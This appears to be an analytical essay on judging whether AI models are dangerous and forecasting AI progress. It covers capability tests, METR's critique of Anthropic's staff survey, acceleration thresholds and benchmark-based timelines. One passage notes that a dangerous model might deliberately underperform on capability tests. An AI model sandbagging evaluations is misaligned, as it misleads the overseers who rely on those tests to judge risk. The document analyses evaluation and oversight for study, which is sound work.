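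The bottom right figure is below 1, so the government would have to act unless the trial found that AI made people at least a quarter less productive. Even a measured uplift of exactly 1, meaning no effect, leaves a 5% chance that the real uplift exceeds 2. No plausible result of this trial could sufficiently reassure someone who thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They need evidence from conditions closer to the target, or they should act without waiting for the trial.

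Extra monitoring does little harm compared with withholding a model if the alarm turns out to be false, so monitoring is worth starting at a much lower probability that the danger is real.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails a test that any dangerous model would pass. Easy tests work best for ruling out danger this way. A model that can't follow a simple protocol when given every file it needs is unlikely to manage a harder project by itself. Passing the same test is only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models pass too. Showing that a model is dangerous requires a hard, realistic test that harmless models almost never pass.

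Bayes' rule gives how much each test result should change the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose that, before testing, this probability is 20%, and that dangerous models pass the easy test 98% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Test | Chance the model is dangerous if it fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, and half of harmless models pass | 1% | 33% |
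| Easy, and 95% of harmless models pass | 9% | 21% |
| Hard, and 1% of harmless models pass | 15% | 88% |

The second row describes a saturated test. Nearly every model passes, so a pass barely changes the chance that a model is dangerous. The rare failure is weaker evidence too, because it may only mean that something went wrong during the test. Hard tests can also become less informative if developers train models on similar tasks. If 90% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones passed after such training, a pass would raise the chance only from 20% to 31%.

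Ruling out danger also depends on the 98%, which is easy to overestimate. A dangerous model may fail the test because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, and users may get better results after its release. It may also underperform on purpose. The test also has to cover a skill that the danger requires, because an attacker who can take another route doesn't need the skill the model lacked.

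METR's tests couldn't put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but METR still judged the model probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence. This argument depends on the model's failures, which were only occasional and which a later model could easily stop making.

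### Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in February, when it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its tests of model autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't, it was nowhere near automating AI research, and that AI research would serve as an early proxy for research in other fields.

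The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

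METR, which reviewed the argument in spring 2026, had more serious objections to the survey. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 49%. By the table above, that difference matters a great deal to anyone who would act at 10%. Staff also read in the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could bias the answers toward lower risk, as could following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. It saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

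It is also doubtful that the staff can judge such things well, since developers in METR's first coding trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That error suggests that a survey is a poor basis for a claim of very low risk. It doesn't suggest that this survey understated the risk, because the same error would have made the model look more capable.

METR's most important objection was to the threshold. A model that can't replace a junior researcher on every task might still speed up research dramatically, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. Even a perfect survey therefore couldn't have ruled out all of the danger.

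METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It recommended a larger, more neutral survey with an answer such as "<1% chance". It also recommended measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms.

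### A threshold for the pace of progress

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and includes a threshold for acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

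This threshold is about the company's output, so it can't be compared directly with a survey of how much faster its staff work. Cotra explains that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is the square root of the speedup in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses an algorithm speedup of 2 to 3, which implies a labour speedup of 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find over time, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the doubled pace now takes a labour speedup of about 10.

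Kwa (2026) calculated from merged code that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, if the new code is as good as the old. By the same reasoning, an uplift of exactly 2 would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast, the square root of 2. If algorithms supply between half and two thirds of progress, as Cotra's figures imply, overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, well short of the twofold threshold.

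In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the report's private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. With an estimate that close to the threshold, the chance of being over it is nearly a half whether the error is large or small, unless there is reason to think the estimate is biased. "Not yet" was a misleading way to express this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was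 low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment tried to measure the acceleration itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, and it didn't ask to try the unreleased ones.

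The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of benchmark results. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't have been surprised if actual progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

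If we fit a bell curve to that interval on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the rate exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Public releases are a selected sample of what the company has built, and leaving out unreleased models makes the acceleration harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models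 alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal ones rule this out.

Even a perfectly accurate AECI figure would measure something slightly different from what the threshold specifies. METR compared the new pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy, in Cotra's summary, refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If that rate were, hypothetically, 20% above METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The policy also covers capabilities overall, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to more complex work.

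METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Whether a threshold has been crossed could therefore depend on whether it applies to AI's own contribution or to total progress.

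In informal polls, staff also estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

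Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is believable, and withholding them might even be good for safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR disclosed the redactions, and also that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. During the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

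On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the report Anthropic published the day before with its newest model, Mythos 5.2. That report said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing is based on expected future models and the company's overall pace, while the report covers one existing model. But someone who read only the filing would think the danger was much closer than someone who read only the report.

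### Acting on the upper bound

One response to this uncertainty is to act whenever the upper end of the plausible range crosses a threshold. In the invented example, the 95% interval for real uplift runs from 0.6 to 3.2 once it includes transport error, so the government would restrict the model. The main argument for this rule is that some mistakes can't be undone. The rule also gives developers a reason to produce better evidence, because those who run small trials or hide their data would face wide intervals and earlier restrictions. Under this rule, METR's upper figure of 2.8 would have been enough to act on without Anthropic's forecast.

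Some people inside the AI industry also worry about waiting too long. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up.

But with errors this large, the rule would restrict almost everything. A trial that found no effect would still have an upper limit of 2.3, above the threshold of 2. Restrictions also affect people who were never a danger. When Anthropic sent dual-use biology questions from Fable 5 to a different model, the change affected ordinary biologists as well as any attackers. Withholding a model also prevents people from learning how it behaves in use, which was some of METR's best evidence about Opus 4.6. Releasing a model to a small group first could provide part of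 that evidence at lower risk. This would be less useful when a single successful attack is enough to cause the harm, because months without an incident can't show that the next month will be safe.

The case for using upper bounds is therefore strongest when underestimating the risk would be catastrophic and the restriction does little harm or is temporary. For a permanent ban on a widely useful model, it seems better to compare the expected harm of wrongly banning it with that of wrongly allowing it than to rely on the worst plausible value.

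Regulators have begun to ask for the evidence this kind of decision needs, though mostly for other uses of AI. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* is about systems that make claims about people, such as software that predicts how long job applicants will stay. An employer might read a low prediction as a sign of laziness and reject the applicant. Even if the prediction is accurate, it may not justify the judgment or the rejection, because people also leave jobs when the conditions are bad.

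For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act already has a provision on assumptions about what data measure and represent. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, separates construct, internal and external validity and recommends a response when a system is used outside the conditions in which it was validated. The paper would go further and require a "Validity Case" for each important claim, in which an institution would state the claim, give the evidence and its limits, and say in advance what happens if the justification fails, such as a narrower permitted use or withdrawal of the claim.

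When the evidence gives only a range, the paper's test is whether the proposed action is justified at every value in it. This works well when the range is narrow. But if the range is 0.6 to 3.2 and the threshold is 2, neither releasing the model freely nor restricting it passes, so the decision still depends on how harmful each mistake would be. A smaller step, such as a limited release with close monitoring, is more likely to pass.

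A Validity Case would still have improved Anthropic's February argument. It would have required Anthropic to say what survey result would change its mind and to defend using AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic did commit to more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but five of the 16 initial survey answers led only to follow-up conversations.

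## Forecasts built on benchmark trends

Anthropic's November filing took into account models the company hadn't built yet, so its statement about the threshold was partly a forecast. Many public forecasts of this kind start from a benchmark trend. The forecaster picks a score that should be enough for some real-world effect, such as replacing a company's programmers, and works out when the trend will reach that score.

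### From a trend to a date

If METR's time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a required length H* after

T = d × log₂(H* / H₀) months.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and that the horizon doubles every four months. Suppose also that an AI needs a horizon of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work, to replace a programmer. Reaching that horizon would take six doublings, or 24 months.

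The calculation relies on several assumptions to apply test results to real work. The 16-hour figure depends on real tasks being no harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, and the four-month figure depends on AI improving as fast on real work as on the test. The forecast also depends on companies using the AI as soon as it can do the work, although slow code reviews and other bottlenecks could delay them. Finally, the calculation keeps d fixed, but AI that speeds up AI research would shorten it.

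### Constant and growing gaps

If real tasks are harder by a constant factor g, the horizon on real work is the test horizon divided by g. It reaches H* only when the test horizon reaches g × H*, so the date moves by

delay = d × log₂ g.

With g = 10 and a four-month doubling time, the delay is 4 × 3.32 = 13 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be 23 months. Even the 33-fold gap that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI's internal work gives a delay of only 20 months with four-month doubling.

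For some work, g is less than 1 and the forecast date moves earlier. Cotra estimated a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks when METR's test gave about 12 hours. By the formula, this puts AI at least a year further ahead on those tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check.

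The delay is much longer if AI also improves more slowly on real work. Suppose the real horizon starts ten times shorter than the test horizon and doubles only every eight months. The test horizon doubles twice in that time, so the gap itself doubles every eight months and reaches 80 after two years. These are the waiting times in months:

| Doublings needed on the test | No gap | Constant tenfold gap | Growing gap |
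|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 51 |
| 6 | 24 | 37 | 75 |
| 9 | 36 | 49 | 99 |

The constant gap adds 13 months in every row, while the growing gap adds 39 months in the first row and 63 in the last. So a forecaster who corrects for a tenfold gap but keeps the test's doubling time could still be several years too early.

### Data that would tell them apart

A single comparison of test and real work can't show which case is true, because the gap starts at 10 in both. After a year it would be 10 in one case and 28 in the other. If each estimate of the gap has a standard error of a factor of 1.5 (an invented figure), the change in the gap would differ between the two cases by 1.8 standard errors after one year and 3.6 after two.

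METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests having older models try the work that people now give to newer ones. Because both would do the same tasks, researchers would not mistake harder assignments for slower progress. But the sample should come from all of a company's work. People give some tasks only to the newest model because older ones failed at them, and a sample of those tasks would exaggerate the improvement.

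Repeated uplift trials would be a more direct basis for forecasts than benchmark trends. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than the time horizon if someone had run a good study every six months. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's trial method as now unreliable. If developers withhold more work from the trials as the tools improve, a series of trials could show a growing gap between benchmark results and uplift even if the true gap stayed the same.

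The data so far are mixed on whether the gap is constant or growing. METR found similar growth rates in several fields with very different horizons, as a constant gap would produce. Naam found slow growth on OpenAI's internal work, which suggests a growing gap. A growing gap also has a plausible cause. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder for developers to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The poor results on METR's new judgement tasks fit this explanation, but they show the size of the gap at only one date, not whether it is growing.

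### The gap in timelines models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in December 2025 that extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can replace all of an AI company's programmers, a milestone the group calls an Automated Coder. The model represents the gap between test tasks and real work through the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. This parameter covers both the length of real projects and how much harder they are than test tasks, so users can't see how large a gap the forecasters assumed.

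The forecasters guessed the required horizon. One of them wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Those two values differ by a factor of 1,200, or about 10.2 doublings, which would take 41 months at four months per doubling.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the forecast forward by 4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6 months. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with some smaller changes, these revisions moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

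The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The group prefers superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. It argues that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. With Kokotajlo's original parameters, switching to exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034, although a four-month doubling time moved it up to 2030. METR notes that changing the parameter that controls the superexponential acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

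A constant gap also adds less delay when doublings get faster. In the invented example, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The six doublings then take 19 months instead of 24, and a tenfold gap adds about 6 months instead of 13.

METR's simplified model, by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures model has 33, and it doesn't use time horizons. It estimates the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate as

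f = 1 / (1 + (E₀/E)^v)

where E is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. E₀ is the level at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v describes how quickly further gains in capability lead to more automation. If real work is harder than expected by a constant factor, E₀ is higher. If capability gains carry over to real work more slowly than expected, v is lower.

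Kwa calls the assumptions behind the parameters "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. One is that AI could automate 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which in this model corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Another is that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2, which means effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the share of tasks AI could automate from 50% to 73%.

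The time needed to automate most tasks depends heavily on v. In the model, algorithms initially improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. By a rough calculation, if that rate continued, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at one end of the range for 1/v and 7.5 years at the other. Starting from 25% instead of 50% would add only 0.6 to 1.8 years.

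In the full model, automation speeds up research while growth in computing power eventually slows. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In METR's sensitivity analysis, the date depended most on v and on how quickly algorithmic improvements get harder to find. The date moved to 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. Kwa thinks testing the model on past data is probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

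An older method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* first predicts when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then separately estimates how long the step from there to real work will take. This makes the gap between the benchmark and real work easier to discuss, but a saturated benchmark can't be used to measure it.

### Feedback from AI research

Both models allow for AI speeding up its own development, and recent evidence suggests that the AI Futures model underestimated this effect. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model from less than three months earlier.

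The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers. Keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027, while the simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's predicted dates moved later. These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

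If AI sped up all progress by a factor of 1.7, the delay from a tenfold gap would fall from 13 months to 8. But the speedup depends on how well AI does real research. If AI is worse at research than benchmarks suggest, the speedup also starts later, and the simple formula underestimates the delay.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, this increases the total research effort, and greater effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings mainly strengthen the case for the first stage. They also show that research could go about twice as fast without running short of computing power for experiments, but a shortage could still slow it later. Applying today's speedup to much more capable models assumes that these relationships will hold at capability levels nobody has observed.

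### Forecasts and outcomes

Before METR's first trial, economists and machine-learning researchers expected AI to cut task times by nearly 40%, but it increased them by 19%. Some expectations for 2025 were also too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached only about 2 hours 17 minutes.

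Progress in 2026 was faster than many people expected. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came the next month, so more than half of the year's expected doublings had happened within weeks. In March, Cotra guessed on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon reported in November, about a working week, is between the two forecasts, although METR had changed its test by then.

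Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
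| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

The AI 2027 scenario has been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research in November was five months ahead of the scenario.

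Most of the errors in 2026 were about test scores, so they don't show that tests and real use are only loosely connected, even though we would expect a loose connection to produce errors in both directions. If real effects always fell short of test results by the same factor, forecasters could learn it and correct for it. The last row of the table is more informative. Forecasters expected modest scores and small economic effects, but the scores were much higher and the effects were still small. If they had known the scores in advance, they would probably have predicted larger effects, though those may still come.

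A forecast of real work can also be correct when the forecaster is wrong about how test results relate to it. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the test horizon and the real horizon grow at the same rate, and expects both to grow fourfold in a year. The real horizon grows fourfold, but the test horizon grows sixteenfold. The forecast for real work is right, but if the forecaster had known the test result in advance, they would have predicted sixteenfold growth for real work too, which is too high by a factor of four.

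### Trusting the trend despite errors in its level

The trend has predicted later results well, which is the best argument for relying on it. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and doubling every four months would make that 40 hours a year later. METR's newer test found about the same length, a working week. People who expected growth to slow did worse. For example, Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one, and AI stayed on the faster trend.

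Errors in the level also shift forecasts only slightly while growth is this fast. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks, the models' estimated horizons became 28% to 47% longer. With a four-month doubling time, that brings a forecast forward by about two months at most.

However, these successes show only that test results predict later test results. Naam's comparison, despite its small scope, is still the strongest evidence against applying the growth rate to real work. The acceleration Epoch AI found may also be limited to programming and mathematics, so a forecast for other work may need the older, slower rate.

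Extending the trend to much longer tasks is also risky. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the test it used before November. Nguyen and Fithian showed that some past doublings were much easier for AI than others, and future ones may be just as uneven. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, the faster trend that began in 2024 supports forecasts only until about 2029.

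The trend is therefore a good guide to which checkable tasks AI will complete in the next year or two. For real work, it seems safer to give dates for both a constant and a growing gap. In the invented example, AI would be able to replace a programmer after 37 months if the gap stays constant and after 75 if it grows. A more precise date would require measuring the gap at least twice.
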